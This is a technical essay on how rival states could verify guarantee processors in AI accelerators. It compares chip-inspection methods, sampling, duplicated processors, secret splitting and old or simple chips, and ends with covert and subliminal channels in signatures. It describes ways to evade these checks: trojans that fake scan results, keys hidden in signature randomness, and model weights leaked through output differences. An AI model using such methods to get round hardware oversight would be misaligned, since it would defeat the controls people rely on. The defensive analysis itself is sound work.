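3. The layout, a file with the exact position and shape of every cell and wire. Filler cells, which perform no logic, occupy the gaps. An engineer could put a working cell where a filler should be.
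4. The masks, patterned plates that the factory uses to project the layout onto silicon. Whoever prepares them could edit the layout first.
5. The wafer, a disc of silicon on which the factory builds many copies of the chip, with the transistors at the bottom and layers of wiring above. The factory could use a second set of masks for some wafers.
6. The package, the casing and contacts that each chip receives after the factory cuts up the wafer. Somebody could substitute another chip here or during shipping.

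If somebody replaced the AND gate with an OR gate at step 3, the chip would accept any file that meets either condition, so it would run unsigned firmware with the version number 99. The published logic description would still be correct, and the change would affect one cell among perhaps millions.

Substitution at the last step may not require access to the original factory. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a survey of memory cards that all carried the same brand and capacity. Dissolving the casings in acid revealed very different chips inside.

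A check at one step provides little assurance if the person performing it is colluding with whoever made a change at another. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) proposes a way to measure how serious a threat becomes when adversaries at different stages cooperate. B should assume collusion across all the steps, since A's chipmaker controls at least the first three and chooses the companies that carry out the rest.

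### The main methods

B can check finished chips in several ways, from cheap tests to very slow imaging. In the table, a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre and a nanometre (nm) is a thousandth of a micron. A term such as "28 nm process" refers to a generation of manufacturing, and a smaller number means smaller circuits.

| Method | Finest detail | Time | Equipment | Does the chip survive? | Smallest change it can show |
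|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional test | No image | Usually seconds | Standard test equipment | Yes | One gate, if a test pattern triggers it |
| Power and timing comparison | No image | Short enough to test every chip | Electronic measuring instruments | Yes | A change larger than the normal differences between chips |
| Infrared imaging | About 1 micron | Seconds per square millimetre | Hundreds to thousands of dollars | Yes | About one gate in a 130 nm process, a couple of dozen one-bit registers at 22 nm |
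| Removal of layers and electron microscopy | A few nanometres | 12 to 50 hours per square millimetre in the main study | A specialised laboratory | No | One added or replaced gate, though not reliably at 28 nm |
| X-ray ptychography | 4 nm in a tiny sample, about 19 nm in a larger one | 40 hours for a sample less than 5 microns wide | A synchrotron, an X-ray source the size of a building | Not at the finest resolution | Individual transistors, in the small area examined |

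### Functional, power and timing tests

Almost every chip goes through a scan test at the factory. Designers add a path that links the chip's registers, each of which stores one bit, into a chain. The tester loads a pattern of bits through the chain, lets the logic run, and reads the result.

A tester would quickly expose the OR gate by setting "signature valid" to 0 and "version high enough" to 1, because an AND gate then outputs 0 and an OR gate outputs 1. Two inputs have only four possible patterns, but the number doubles with each additional register, so nobody can try them all on a large circuit.

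A trojan could also be designed to pass the scan test. Hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang explains in bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* that a chip can detect when a scan is running. An altered chip could contain a copy of the original logic and use it only during the scan. Scan tests are good at finding accidental manufacturing faults, but they cannot by themselves rule out sabotage.

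B would have trouble running the test in any case. Chipmakers keep the test patterns secret, and they often disable the chain permanently before sale because an attacker could use it to read a chip's secrets. Huang suggests letting users run the test first and disable the chain afterwards. Aarne and Petrie want every guarantee processor tested by someone other than the manufacturer, ideally an international body, several member states or both. That would stop A's chipmaker from hiding a failed test, but it wouldn't help against a chip built to fake a passing result.

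A tester can also measure a chip's power use and how long signals take to cross it. Extra circuits need some power, and an extra gate on a path delays the signal slightly. The tester runs the same program on many chips and looks for unusual ones. According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), screening like this is attractive because the more conclusive methods need specialised laboratories, skilled analysts and a lot of time per device, so organisations normally reserve them for small samples or chips they already suspect.

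Chips without a trojan also differ from one another, even when they come from the same wafer. Repeated measurements remove random noise but not these differences. In bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), Huang estimates that somebody could add a few kilobytes of hidden memory to a small 22 nm chip without recognisably changing its power use. If A had put the same trojan in all 10,000 chips, none of them would look unusual, so B would need at least one chip that it already knew had no trojan for comparison.

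### Infrared light through the back of the chip

Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent to infrared light with a wavelength of roughly 1,000 to 1,100 nm. An ordinary digital camera with its infrared filter removed can detect some of this light. Huang shines an infrared lamp through the back of a chip and photographs the reflection from the lowest layer of metal, just above the transistors. This works even when the chip is soldered to a circuit board, as long as the package leaves the back of the chip exposed.

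The wavelength limits how much detail an image can show. Each pixel in Huang's sharpest images from 2023 covered about 1.13 microns, more than the height of a typical logic gate in a 28 nm process, which is about 0.8 microns. Such an image could not show whether a gate was an AND gate or an OR gate. It can show large blocks, such as memories and processor cores, and roughly how much logic a region contains.

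By 2024 Huang had built a machine that photographed a whole chip automatically in minutes. He hoped users could buy simpler equipment for hundreds or perhaps thousands of dollars and compare their pictures with his. In a 130 nm process, he thought the method had a reasonable chance of counting every gate on a chip. At 22 nm, it could limit hidden logic to a couple of dozen extra registers. In the most advanced processes, the method might reliably detect a trojan only if it contained hundreds of gates.

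Huang's 2026 post applies the idea to the Baochip-1x, a 22 nm chip with partly public source code and a package designed for infrared inspection. The number of memory blocks in the pictures matched the number in the source code. Several kilobytes of extra memory could otherwise have remained hidden behind a secret sequence of inputs, but Huang estimates that the pictures reduce this to a few dozen bytes at most. The detailed pictures came from an expensive laser microscope, but he says even a basic home set-up would reveal an extra memory block.

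Even a few dozen bytes of hidden memory can be harmful, since a 256-bit cryptographic key takes up only 32 bytes. The attacker would also have to hide the logic that stored and used the key. Huang concedes on bunniestudios that somebody with special access to the factory might add an extra row of memory cells without detection, but he thinks the pictures would probably reveal it at 22 nm.

Infrared imaging is most useful together with a scan test, because each covers a weakness of the other. A trojan needs extra logic to fake the scan results, so designers can make the scan complex enough that faking it would take more gates than an infrared image could miss. Many commercial chips also contain spare gates, which let the maker fix a design error by changing only the wiring. A trojan could use these gates without adding new ones. Huang proposes connecting them to the scan chain so that the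 test shows whether someone has used them. He calls the combined result highly reliable but not certain, because both the image and the test patterns can miss something.

### The Bochum experiment

An electron microscope can show features of a few nanometres, but only on the surface. To see the transistors, an examiner has to remove the material covering them, which destroys the chip. In a study presented in May 2023, Puschner and colleagues tested whether this method could reveal very small trojans in real chips. The team included researchers from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, and worked with Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office.

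Team member Thorben Moos, who had designed four chips during his doctoral research and had them manufactured, played the attacker, or "red team". As Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains, he couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so he changed the layout files instead. Replacing a working cell with a filler in the file would make the real chip appear to contain an added cell, and changing a cell's type would make the chip appear to contain a replacement.

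Moos made ten changes per chip at random positions. The "blue team" had to find them without knowing exactly what to look for or where:

1. It milled away material from the back of the chip and removed the remaining silicon with a chemical.
2. It photographed the lowest layers with an electron microscope. The picture of the 65 nm chip consists of 4,225 separate images.
3. It joined the images, aligned them with the layout and corrected a slight distortion.
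4. To find added cells, its software searched for the small metal connections of working cells in places where the layout had only fillers.
5. To find replaced cells, the software compared each cell with a reference picture of the type named in the layout.

| | 90 nm chip | 65 nm chip | 40 nm chip | 28 nm chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area examined | 2.089 mm² | 1.848 mm² | 1.052 mm² | 0.962 mm² |
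| Number of cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

(An earlier slide in the same presentation reverses the numbers of added and replaced cells. The table follows the results.)

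The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.41 million cells. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The images were too noisy for the software to tell some similar cells apart, which gets harder as cells shrink. Puschner and colleagues expect a better microscope, or software that copes with poor images, to help. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, also recommended working in a clean room, because a single hair or speck of dust on the 28 nm chip can cover a whole row of cells.

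The software raised 517 false alarms, 161 of them from dust or debris. That is only one for every 6,600 cells, but of the 367 cells flagged on the 28 nm chip, only seven were real changes. Somebody would have to examine every flagged cell. In a dispute between A and B, A could plausibly blame dust for almost any of them, so B would want images good enough to convince a third party.

The blue team found all 16 added cells, which is especially encouraging, although with so small a sample the true miss rate could still be as high as about 17%. A trojan that waits for a secret number normally needs extra logic to recognise it, and several added cells would be much harder to hide than one. A replaced cell is harder to see, but replacing the AND gate changes what the chip does in ordinary use, so a functional test is more likely to find it. B would therefore gain much more from combining inspection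 with functional testing than from using either alone.

The experiment left out some harder cases. Moos placed his changes at random, whereas a real attacker could choose cells that look alike. The blue team examined only the lowest layers of each chip, so it would probably have missed a change to the connections in the upper layers of wiring that left every cell in place.

### X-ray ptychography

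X-rays pass through a chip's wiring, so they can show all of its layers in three dimensions. Ordinary X-ray microscopes have difficulty resolving fine detail because no lens can focus X-rays finely enough. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), which describes a laboratory X-ray instrument, gives a typical resolution of 300 nm to 1 micron for commercial tools.

Ptychography computes an X-ray image instead of forming it with a lens. The examiner moves the sample through the beam in small overlapping steps and records the pattern of scattered X-rays at each position. An algorithm combines these patterns into a sharp image, and images from many angles give a three-dimensional model.

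Researchers at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute reached a resolution of 15 nm this way in 2017 and then made little progress for several years, until they discovered that the X-ray beam was wobbling. The institute's *New X-ray world record* describes how they replaced each long exposure with many short ones, sorted these by beam position, and added together those that matched. This improved the resolution to 4 nm on a sample from a commercial chip of the 7 nm generation.

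The X-rays used in ptychography are non-destructive, but this experiment was destructive because the researchers used an ion beam to cut a piece less than 5 microns wide out of the chip. In an earlier experiment, they examined a 16 nm chip at a resolution of 18.9 nm without cutting out a piece like this.

The 4 nm image took 40 hours of data collection, which an upgrade to the X-ray source could in theory reduce to one hour (Physics Today, 2024). A square millimetre has the area of about 51,000 round samples 5 microns wide. Imaging that many would take over 230 years at 40 hours each, or almost six years at one hour each. B could use this method to examine a suspicious spot, or to learn how the factory builds a particular cell, but not to search an entire chip for an unknown change.

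More recent work has improved the instruments. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes faster ways to collect data and lists the imaging of intact chips as an advantage over electron microscopy. *BeST* (2026), which presents a new way to reconstruct three-dimensional images, includes a test at the DESY research centre in Hamburg on a 40 nm microcontroller that had first been thinned from the back. *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections* (2026) reports a resolution finer than its 30 nm test features, but on a gold pattern rather than a chip. B cannot learn from these papers how often an examiner would find a planted change, and the Bochum experiment is still the best evidence on that question.

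### How these results compare with AI chips

TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips in 4 nm-class processes. The most advanced process in the Bochum experiment was 28 nm, several generations older. Process names no longer correspond to the size of any one feature, but newer processes produce much denser circuits. Within the experiment, the number of cells per square millimetre rose sevenfold, from about 217,000 on the 90 nm chip to 1.5 million on the 28 nm chip.

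An accelerator's size is just as serious a problem. At the pace of the 28 nm test, one electron microscope would need about three and a half years (30,700 hours) to photograph a chip of 820 square millimetres. At the same rate of false alarms per square millimetre, there would be about 307,000 to check. Smaller circuits would also need finer images. A faster microscope or several working in parallel would reduce the time, but B can't expect to inspect accelerators routinely.

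Infrared imaging also has trouble with chips made in some of the newest processes, which put power wiring on the back, where it blocks the light. Huang told a reader that he knew of no reliable way except X-ray ptychography to check whether a factory had built the most advanced chips correctly. He therefore recommends keeping secret keys and cryptography on a separate, simpler chip made in an older process.

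One microscope could photograph a 4-square-millimetre guarantee processor made on a 28 nm process in about 150 hours, and the inspection would produce around 1,500 false alarms. That is a reasonable amount of work for a government laboratory, which supports the flexHEG idea of a separate guarantee processor.

Petrie and Aarne point out that a guarantee processor is harder to tamper with if it is built into the accelerator. But the accelerator's advanced manufacturing process would make the processor's circuits much harder for B to inspect. A separate chip would be easier for B to inspect but would give A more connections to protect.

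An older process may also be too slow for the interlock. Huang thinks a separate chip that he could inspect would handle about 10 gigabits per second, whereas Nvidia's ConnectX-8 network card can carry 800. An inspectable chip could hold the keys and check the rules, but encrypting all the traffic would probably require a newer process or many older chips working in parallel.

### Finding a trustworthy design to compare with

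The blue team trusted the basic design and looked for differences between the layout and the chip. Puschner and colleagues assumed that the attacker was in the factory or had access to the chip during transport, and that every earlier step was free of trojans. These assumptions fit a company that designs its own chip and distrusts its manufacturer. In the sale between rivals, B also distrusts the designer.

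If A's chipmaker added the OR gate to the layout before sending it to the factory, the finished chip would match the layout and the blue team's method would find nothing. B must therefore check that the layout matches the published logic description before using the layout as a reference.

B could try to repeat the design steps with the same tools, much as it rebuilds a binary from source code. It could also use software to work out the connections between cells from the layout and prove that the resulting circuit is logically equivalent to the published description. Chip designers already use such equivalence checks to catch their own mistakes. B would need to know what each type of cell does and run the check on its own computers.

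Even with an open project such as OpenTitan, B could check that the right cells were in the right places but could not compare the unpublished parts, such as the voltage sensors, with an agreed design. The parties would have to give inspectors access to the layouts of those parts or accept that B could not make this comparison.

Inspectors may not need the full layout, though. Puschner and colleagues published reduced design files along with their images and software, and their code uses a file with only the standard cells and the lowest layer of metal. A's chipmaker might share such a file more readily than the full layout. However, B could check only what the file contained, and would need another way to check the upper wiring and any other parts left out.

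A chip that B already trusts could replace the layout as a reference. Inspectors could photograph that chip in infrared light or measure its power use, then compare the other chips with it. But B first needs a reason to trust it. If B destroys a chip to examine it properly, B gets reliable images but no longer has the chip itself, and must assume that the factory built the others in the same way.

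Even a perfect match would not prove that a chip is unaltered. Huang notes that researchers have described alterations that would not show up in infrared, electron-microscope or X-ray images.

### Whether B inspected the chip it will use

Huang points out that an inspection shows the state of a chip when it is examined, but the chip's owner needs to know its state in use. If B sends a chip to a laboratory and gets it back by courier, somebody could swap it on the way back. Electron microscopy avoids this risk only because it destroys the chip.

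The secure enclosure makes timing even more important, because B can't photograph the back of a guarantee processor sealed inside it without breaking the seal. B's inspectors would have to take infrared pictures before assembly, then watch the chips until the enclosures were sealed. For transport between facilities, Aarne and Petrie recommend very secure, tamper-evident packaging. They also want representatives of the major groups of states present wherever production takes place.

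At five seconds per square millimetre, photographing 10,000 processors of 4 square millimetres each in infrared would take about 56 hours, plus handling time. Imaging them all with one electron microscope would take around 170 years and destroy every processor. B could realistically photograph every processor in infrared and examine a few with an electron microscope, destroying those few. How much B could infer about the rest would depend on how many it destroyed and whether A could predict which ones B would choose.

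## Sampling, duplication and simpler hardware: ways to trust chips that nobody has fully inspected

State B will destroy a few of its 10,000 guarantee processors to examine them, and will have to use the rest without examining them as closely. It can still calculate how likely its sample was to include an altered chip.

### One device in a thousand

Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a small random sample of finished devices, for example one in 1,000, much more thoroughly than the rest. Examiners would feed each device many unusual inputs, tamper with it to see whether it disables itself, and photograph its chips in enough detail to compare them with the agreed design. They could perform the most expensive steps on only part of the sample. For B's purchase, one in 1,000 means ten devices. Photographing ten guarantee processors of 4 square millimetres each would take one microscope about two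 months at the pace of the Bochum team's 28 nm test.

Suppose A's chipmaker has altered n devices, and examiners pick each device with probability p. A single altered device escapes with probability 1 − p. All n escape with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance that the examiners pick at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

The table uses p = 0.001. In the last column, examiners recognise an altered device only half the time, which has the same effect as halving p.

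| Altered devices | Chance of picking at least one | Chance of recognising at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% |

(Aarne and Petrie also give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000, but their footnote describes the formula 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> as the chance that the sample includes none of them. That chance is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, or 37%.)

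A recognition rate of one half is plausible, since the Bochum team missed three of the six replaced cells on its 28 nm chip. But the last column assumes that examiners have an independent chance of spotting the change in each altered device. If A made the same change in all of them and the microscope cannot show it, the examiners will miss it however many chips they destroy. B might therefore gain more from a second method of examination than from a larger sample.

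The two states need a sample that A cannot predict and B cannot rig. They could choose serial numbers with a coin-flip protocol, which Cankaya and colleagues use for a different purpose. Each state picks a random number and sends the other its hash. Once both have the hashes, they reveal the numbers, check them against the hashes and combine them. The result is unpredictable as long as one of the numbers was random. They should do this after the factory has finished the devices, so that A cannot keep altered ones out of the sample.

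Sampling works best against mass cheating. To break the training limit on its own flexHEG chips, A would have to alter thousands of them, and examiners would probably catch it. But stealing a model may take only one compromised device, as Aarne and Petrie note, and the sample would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of including that device. A larger sample would not solve this problem. Examiners would have to pick about 26% of all devices to have a 95% chance of including at least one of ten altered ones, and they would destroy most of the devices they picked.

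### Watching production

Because sampling is poor at detecting small numbers of altered chips, Aarne and Petrie combine it with controls at the factory. Cameras would run continuously, and the blocs would have their own observers there. Factory machines could be locked to the agreed design, so producing anything else would need permission from an international body. Staff would undergo background checks for links to intelligence agencies.

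Chips from each production line would go to randomly chosen test sites, so a factory working with one corrupt test site couldn't send all its altered chips to that site. Each customer would also receive a random mix of devices. If A wanted 3,000 altered devices in its own data centres but received only half of the factory's output, it would have to alter about 6,000, and the chance that the sample included an altered device would rise to 99.8%.

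Random assignment gives B less protection against theft. If B buys a tenth of the output, A would need to alter 29 devices for a 95% chance that at least one reached B, and the sample would include at least one of the 29 only about 3% of the time. In the original sale, where all 10,000 chips go to B, random assignment gives no protection unless the two states draw the chips from a larger stock.

Aarne and Petrie think it would be extremely difficult to get even a few altered chips past all these controls, because an attacker would have to compromise the machines, the random assignment and a test site, and the chips would still have to escape the final sample. That is plausible, but it depends on the controls failing independently, and an observer in a factory can't see a changed logic gate. Aarne and Petrie would test the process by rewarding authorised teams, including intelligence agencies,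 for defeating it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) also recommends several layers of defence, with the strictest checks for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. In a flexHEG, that would be the guarantee processor.

### Processors made by rivals

If A and B cannot agree on one guarantee processor, each could make its own. Aarne and Petrie describe a device in which everything passes through two processors with the same specification, one from each bloc. If their outputs differ, the device locks down. If A's processor approved a training run above the limit, B's would reject it and the run would stop. A false result would pass only if somebody had compromised both processors.

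But either processor can now stop the accelerator by itself. A could design its processor to give a wrong answer on a certain date, which would lock down all of B's chips. B could work out afterwards which processor was wrong, but it would have lost the use of its chips in the meantime.

Petrie and Aarne suggest buying three processors from different manufacturers and letting the majority decide. (They call this "¾ voting", but a majority of three is two.) They also warn that using several manufacturers may increase the risk that one compromised processor sabotages the chip. That risk depends on the voting rule. The percentages below assume that each processor has an illustrative 10% chance of being compromised, independent of the others, and that compromised processors work together.

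| Arrangement | Compromised processors needed to pass a false result | Compromised processors needed to block the chip |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) |
| Two that must match | 2 (1%) | 1 (19%) |
| Three that must all match | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (27%) |
| Three, with two deciding | 2 (2.8%) | 2 (2.8%) |

Requiring all processors to match gives the best protection against deception and the worst against blocking. Majority voting gives reasonable protection against both, but it needs a third manufacturer that neither state controls. If the third processor came from an ally of A, A's bloc could outvote B's processor every time. Aarne and Petrie think duplication is most feasible when there are only two blocs and states trust the other members of their own bloc, but a neutral third manufacturer is hardest to find in that situation.

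The processors must also be independent in practice. If they came from the same factory or were designed with the same flawed software, one attack could compromise all of them. They must also receive the same clock readings and random numbers, or their outputs will differ even when none has been compromised. Aarne and Petrie leave these details open.

Whatever the rule, some circuit has to compare the outputs. Anyone who could alter that circuit could make it ignore all the processors, so Aarne and Petrie say it needs a secure enclosure that both blocs trust. They suggest putting one enclosure inside another, each made by a different bloc. By the earlier calculation for a 700-watt chip, a second copper wall would make the chip another 43 °C hotter, bringing it to about 106 °C, so designers would need thinner walls or liquid cooling.

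In Aarne and Petrie's example, duplication might raise the extra cost of security from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price. By their rough standard, developers would not accept an extra cost of 10% to satisfy a regulation, but they would accept up to 20% if the project had high-level support.

A cheaper option is for each bloc to make the enclosures for the other's chips. A would want to build a strong enclosure for B's chips, and B could keep A away from the chips afterwards. Aarne and Petrie don't recommend this for guarantee processors, because A could leave a flaw in the licensing system that would let A restrict B's chips.

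### Splitting a secret between chips

Comparing outputs does not protect secrets. If two processors both hold the key that signs attestations, a thief needs to compromise only one of them. Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017) avoid this in *A Touch of Evil* by splitting the key. They built Myst, a circuit board with 120 commercial security chips that can sign and decrypt messages together without any chip ever holding the whole key.

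For example, three chips could split a key by each secretly picking a number, say 37, 85 and 12. The key is 34, the last two digits of their sum, 134. A thief who learns 37 and 85 still knows nothing about the key, because the third number could make those last two digits anything from 00 to 99. Real keys are far longer, and the chips use their shares of the key to produce a joint signature without adding them up.

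If k chips share a key and each is independently compromised with probability e, the key is safe with probability 1 − e<sup>k</sup>. With three chips and the same illustrative 10%, that is 99.9%. Mavroudis and colleagues stress that the chips should come from separate supply chains. Even if every chip were compromised, the key would stay safe unless all the attackers cooperated.

A and B could each supply some of the chips that hold shares of a device's signing key, so that neither could forge an attestation alone. But a malicious chip can still stop working, which would block signing if it requires every share. Mavroudis and colleagues also rely on a trusted operator to choose the chips and set them up, a role that rival states would have to share. Myst protects keys, but it doesn't protect a model's weights from a guarantee processor that has to read them to check the rules.

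### Chips whose maker could not plan the attack

A hardware trojan is easier to design if the attacker knows what the chip will do. With a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), the attacker knows less, because a configuration file loaded after manufacture connects the chip's many similar logic blocks into a particular circuit. If A's factory wanted to change the gate that accepts or rejects firmware, it would not know which block would later do that job. B could also load a different arrangement of the same logic into each chip.

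Petrie and Aarne give two more reasons to use FPGAs in a guarantee processor. Anyone can audit a published configuration, and an FPGA's regular structure might make physical changes easier to spot. FPGAs are also fast enough for some of the work. Cankaya and colleagues point to commercial FPGA network equipment that handles 10 to 400 gigabits per second. Huang expected about 10 gigabits per second from a separate chip that he could inspect.

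The chip underneath the configuration still needs checking. Waltoft-Olsen, Øverlier and Dyrkolbotn (2025), in *Trojan-Free FPGA Hardware?*, reviewed ways to detect trojans in an FPGA's own circuits and found none that was feasible for users. One method uses a laser to read the state of the transistors, but users must remove the chip from its board and often open its package. Another learns the chip's normal temperature pattern and looks for deviations, so it may miss a trojan that was there from the start.

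The review is about ordinary users, such as energy companies, and a government laboratory could do more. But an attacker doesn't need to know B's circuit to alter the parts that every FPGA uses, such as the circuit that loads the configuration. A trojan there could read or change any design, and an attacker could make one that shuts the chip down without knowing anything about the design. FPGAs therefore make targeted changes harder, but B still has to inspect the chips.

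Using old chips takes the same idea further. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) addresses a problem much like that of A and B. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a genuine nuclear warhead by measuring its radiation, but the measurements would reveal secrets about its design. The inspector and the host need a device that takes the measurements and shows only "pass" or "fail". The host must trust that the device won't leak anything, and the inspector must trust that the result is genuine. After about 30 years of research, nobody had demonstrated a device that satisfied both.

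Kütt and Glaser built theirs around an Apple IIe computer from the early 1980s and its 6502 processor. They gave two reasons for trusting such old hardware:

- It can do so little that a hidden function would be extremely difficult to fit in. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, while modern processors have billions.
- Its designers in the 1970s could hardly have planned a backdoor for an inspection system that nobody had specified yet, and which then stayed undiscovered for 40 years.

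The 6502 is also unusually easy to check. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its complete circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors. The original chip uses an 8-micron process, so its features are about seven times as wide as a pixel in Huang's sharpest infrared images from 2023.

In the experiment, a detector recorded 262,144 gamma rays per measurement, which took two to three minutes at the expected rate. The computer sorted them by energy into 12 groups and compared the count in each group, M<sub>i</sub>, with the count from a genuine reference object, T<sub>i</sub>:

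χ<sup>2</sup> = Σ (M<sub>i</sub> − T<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup> / T<sub>i</sub>

A large result means that the objects differ. Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt-60 source as the genuine object and added a weak caesium-137 source to make a false one. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of results did not overlap. The program was about 4,000 bytes, short enough for an inspector to read in full.

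This shows that a very simple computer can make a useful inspection decision, but Kütt and Glaser tested it on laboratory sources, not warheads. They had not yet checked that their own chips matched the known circuit, and planned to look into doing so with X-ray microscopy or proof of the chips' age. Age matters because a company still makes the 6502, so a modern chip could pass as an old one. The two cards they added to the computer also contain components that both sides would have to trust.

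B could not run a guarantee processor's full workload on such a chip. The 6502 runs at about a million cycles per second, while an accelerator's PCIe connection can carry 128 gigabytes per second, or 128,000 bytes per 6502 cycle. An old or very simple chip might still do one small job, such as comparing the verdicts of two faster guarantee processors once a minute. Such a chip would suit this job well because both blocs need to trust the circuit that makes the comparison.

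### Observing the cluster from outside

The gateway proposed by Cankaya and colleagues, which hashes all traffic entering or leaving a data centre, doesn't depend on an inspected chip at all. If A inspected B's data centre, it would work roughly like this:

1. A device called a warden overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, such as freely chosen numbers in its header. It takes the new numbers from a coin-flip protocol and sends the packets on at fixed times.
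2. A's processor hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends the hashes to A's inspectors through an optical fibre.
3. A passive splitter, which divides the light without any electronics, gives B a copy. B can check that A receives only correct hashes.
4. B's own device controls when the hashes leave, so A's processor cannot signal through their timing. Another splitter lets A check that B's device has not changed them.
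5. Later, A picks some of the hashes. B sends the matching data to a separate facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it produces the same hashes.

A and B don't need a processor that they both trust, because each can watch the other's devices through splitters. The gateway also works with chips that B already owns. If the gateway failed, B's data centre would lose its outside connection, but the accelerators could keep running.

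Both states still have to trust the facility that repeats the computations, since it handles B's data and produces A's evidence. Cankaya and colleagues leave its design to others, but suggest controlling its computers' traffic with similar gateways so that nobody has to trust those computers to keep secrets. B would also have to keep all its outgoing data for as long as the agreement required. Cankaya and colleagues' deliberately high estimate for 100,000 GPUs is 1,260 petabytes a year, or about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. B's 10,000 chips would need about a tenth of that.

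Running the same computation on an AI model twice does not always give exactly the same output, so A has to tolerate small differences, and B could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 fully used GPUs could leak about 40 megabits per second this way in the worst case, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per GPU, leaking that model from B's 10,000 chips would take about 46 days. Making the computations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

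A would also need physical monitoring to make sure that B's data centre had no other connection, including radio or signals sent through the power supply. Nobody has yet tested the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues' simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data centre link carries 100 gigabits per second. However, they cite existing equipment that performs similar tasks at full speed.

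Even a perfect gateway would do less for A than a working flexHEG. The gateway would make it hard for B to export the results of an undeclared training run, but it wouldn't stop B from carrying out the run or using the model inside the data centre. To detect that, A would also need to account for the computing time of B's chips or monitor the traffic between them.

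## Ruling out hidden reporting channels

A guarantee processor has to send signed receipts or attestations so that state A knows state B is keeping the agreement. B can read every message before it leaves. But the processor may have access to B's model weights, data and keys, and B wants to know whether a message could carry some of these to A in a hidden form.

### What counts as a covert channel

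A covert channel sends information in a way the agreed design did not provide for. Most of the theory comes from work on military computers that held both secret and unclassified data. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, notes that whether a channel is covert depends on the policy, because one policy may forbid a data flow that another allows. For A and B, the policy is their agreement's list of what the device may report.

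B could also lose information in two other ways, which need different remedies:

- An agreed report may reveal more than B expected. Suppose A may ask whether a training run was below a limit, and may choose the limit each time. Every answer is a true "yes" or "no", but ten well-chosen questions would place the size of the run in one of 1,024 ranges. B needs a tighter agreement.
- A device may leak by accident. If a processor uses slightly more power when it handles a 1 than a 0, anyone who measures the power may learn a secret key. B needs better engineering, and Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor's cryptography to reveal nothing through timing or power use.

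A hardware trojan could be designed to produce the same power signal. That signal would then be a covert channel, but B couldn't tell this by examining it.

### The missile count that could have revealed the silos

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the modern form of the problem to 1978, when the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count its Minuteman missiles without learning where they were. According to the textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*, trucks would have moved 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos. A Soviet sensor in each silo would have signed a single bit, "missile" or "no missile", and a US facility would have passed the answer to Moscow. The Soviet Union would have received 1,000 answers, 100 of them positive, without knowing which silo each came from.

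The United States was in B's position, with a rival's sealed device on its own territory, and planned to check every message from the device before sending it on. Gustavus Simmons of Sandia, a US weapons laboratory that was helping to design the hardware, noticed that the Soviet device might hide extra bits in its signatures. Ten bits would be enough to identify a silo, because they have 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible values.

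*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) starts with a hidden channel that carries one bit. The host, in this case the United States, uses a key to decrypt each message and confirm that it contains only the agreed text. Unknown to the host, the device has two encryption keys that produce different coded messages, both of which decrypt to the same text. The device uses the first key to send a hidden 0 and the second to send a hidden 1, and the receiver works out which key it used. Simmons called this a subliminal channel because it is in plain view but the host cannot detect it.

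Many signature schemes allow much more than one hidden bit, because each signature depends on a number that the signer is supposed to choose at random. Simmons showed how to exploit this in a scheme by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal. In a toy version, the secret key is 3 and the device signs the message 8 in three steps:

1. It chooses a number r.
2. It calculates x, the remainder when 5<sup>r</sup> is divided by 23.
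3. It finds a number y for which 3x + ry leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 22.

The signature is the pair (x, y). If r is 7, the signature is (17, 19), and if r is 9, it is (11, 7). Both are valid signatures of the same message. Anyone who knows the secret key can solve the equation in step 3 for r, so the device can send them a hidden 7 or 9 while the host sees only a correctly signed 8.

In widely used modern schemes, r is a 256-bit number. If A's chipmaker kept a copy of a chip's secret key, the chip could send A 256 hidden bits with every signature. It could encrypt those bits first to make r look random. Simmons concluded that detecting such a channel would be as hard as breaking the signature scheme. B therefore cannot rule out such a channel by studying the messages, however many it collects.

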